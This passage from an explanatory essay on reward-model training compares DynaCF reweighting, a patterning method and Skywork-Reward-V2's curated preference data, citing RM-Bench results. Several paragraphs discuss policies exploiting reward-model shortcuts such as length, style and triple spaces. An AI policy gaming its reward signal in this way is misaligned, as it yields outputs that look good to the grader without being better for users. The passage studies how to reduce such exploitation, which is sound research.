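Suppose the preferred response leads by 2 points and its two plainer versions lead by 1.7 and 1.5. The average change is 0.4, so the comparison gets a weight of 0.6. If the plainer versions led by 0.8 and 0.6, the average change would be 1.3 and the weight would drop to the minimum of 0.1. The reward model learns less from comparisons where its preference depends heavily on presentation.

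The results depended heavily on when the weights were computed. With a reward model based on Qwen3-4B, ordinary training gave 41.3% accuracy on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. Recomputing the weights throughout training raised accuracy to 50.0%. Computing them only once, before training, gave 38.5%, which was worse than ordinary training, presumably because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were supposed to counter.

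Wang and colleagues' patterning method fits this explanation. It also reweights existing comparisons, but measures their effects only once, after a complete training run. For each comparison, it estimates how extra weight would change the reward model's loss on each split of RM-Bench, then retrains with weights chosen to improve the Hard split. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. DynaCF lost only 0.2 points on Easy. Patterning's result looks more like a shift in the model's preference for style than an improvement in judging content.

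DynaCF needs no new labels and adds about 12% overhead to training. But it can detect only the four kinds of cue its rules cover: length, formatting, verbosity and tone. It also can't always distinguish a shortcut from a deserved preference. A plainer version of a chat response has to share only 55% of its tokens with the original, so it may have lost useful detail, in which case a lower score is correct. The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If all the leads double as the model becomes more confident, the measured changes double too, and more comparisons fall to the minimum weight.

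Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy against the new reward model. Its 50% on the Hard split is no better than guessing, so a policy would probably still find plenty of style to exploit. They tried adding the plainer versions to the training data as winners over the rejected response, but this worked less well than using them only to set weights. They didn't try tie training, which would label the original and its plainer version a tie, though they already had the pairs for it.

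### Better preference data

Perhaps developers should put less effort into correcting for bad data and more into improving the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million comparisons from public sources, selected and relabeled 26 million of them, and trained reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no debiasing method.

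The first stage of their process ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons. People labeled some of them under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to check programs. The pipeline then tested a reward model, trained on the data so far, against the human labels. For each comparison the model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar ones from the unlabeled pool, and language models labeled these using similar human-labeled examples. A second, automatic stage extended the process to millions more comparisons, using reward models from the first stage to decide which existing labels to keep.

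Two of the resulting reward models start from the same Qwen3 models as DynaCF, so they can be roughly compared with it. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench in percent.

| Training | 4B, Easy | 4B, Hard | 8B, Easy | 8B, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, one public dataset | 91.3 | 41.3 | 90.3 | 49.8 |
| DynaCF, same dataset | 91.1 | 50.0 | 90.4 | 54.4 |
| Ordinary loss, 26 million curated pairs | 92.1 | 67.9 | 91.9 | 70.1 |

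The curated data improved accuracy on Hard about three times as much as DynaCF did at 4B, and more than four times as much at 8B. The comparison isn't controlled, since the amount of data and the training settings also differed. The best model trained only on the 26 million curated pairs, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reached 86.5% on Hard, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. The same data gave only 70.1% with Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the choice of base model matters a great deal too. An experimental version of the Llama model, which also learned from discarded comparisons with their labels reversed, reached 93.5%.

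In an earlier version of the experiment, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons failed to improve on the small starting dataset. Having language models filter the data without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by just 0.1 points. Human labels did little better when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, raising the score by 0.4 points. With written guidance for each comparison, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and other tools as well, it was 3.2. This fits the view that the labels are a large part of the problem. People who judge two answers at a glance may rely on length and polish, and they need those cues less when they can check the content.

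The reward models also did well in policy training. Starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks, reinforcement learning with the older 8B Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while the new one raised it to 40.9. With Qwen2.5-7B, both reward models improved the average, the new one by more. Language models judge these benchmarks and may favor long answers, and the comparison gives only final scores, without response lengths. It therefore shows that the new reward model is a better target for optimization, but not how much further a policy could be optimized against it before the gains reversed.

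Wang and colleagues object that good preference data are expensive and that there is a limit to how finely human intuition can shape a reward model. The data may be cheaper than they seem. Liu and colleagues found that about 290,000 curated comparisons were enough to train a reward model that beat the previous best open one, which was almost nine times as large. They estimate that $50,000 would cover this, but they assume 50 cents per human label, which seems low for work that can involve searching for sources and running code.

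Curation also didn't remove every bias. The Llama-based reward model that reached 86.5% on Hard was the same one used in the length-penalty experiment, where it scored padded answers too low and rewarded triple spaces. Even careful labeling of existing comparisons is unlikely to reveal such an error if few of the responses contain triple spaces. A policy optimized against the reward model would produce many more such responses.

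The Skywork pipeline already searches for comparisons that resemble the reward model's mistakes, much as the crowd workers did for NLI. If its pool also included responses from policies trained against the latest reward model, its annotators would check the content of the responses that exploit that model. This would combine careful labels with Wolf and colleagues' retraining loop. A thresholded reward could limit how much the policy gains from the reward model's errors until the next retraining.
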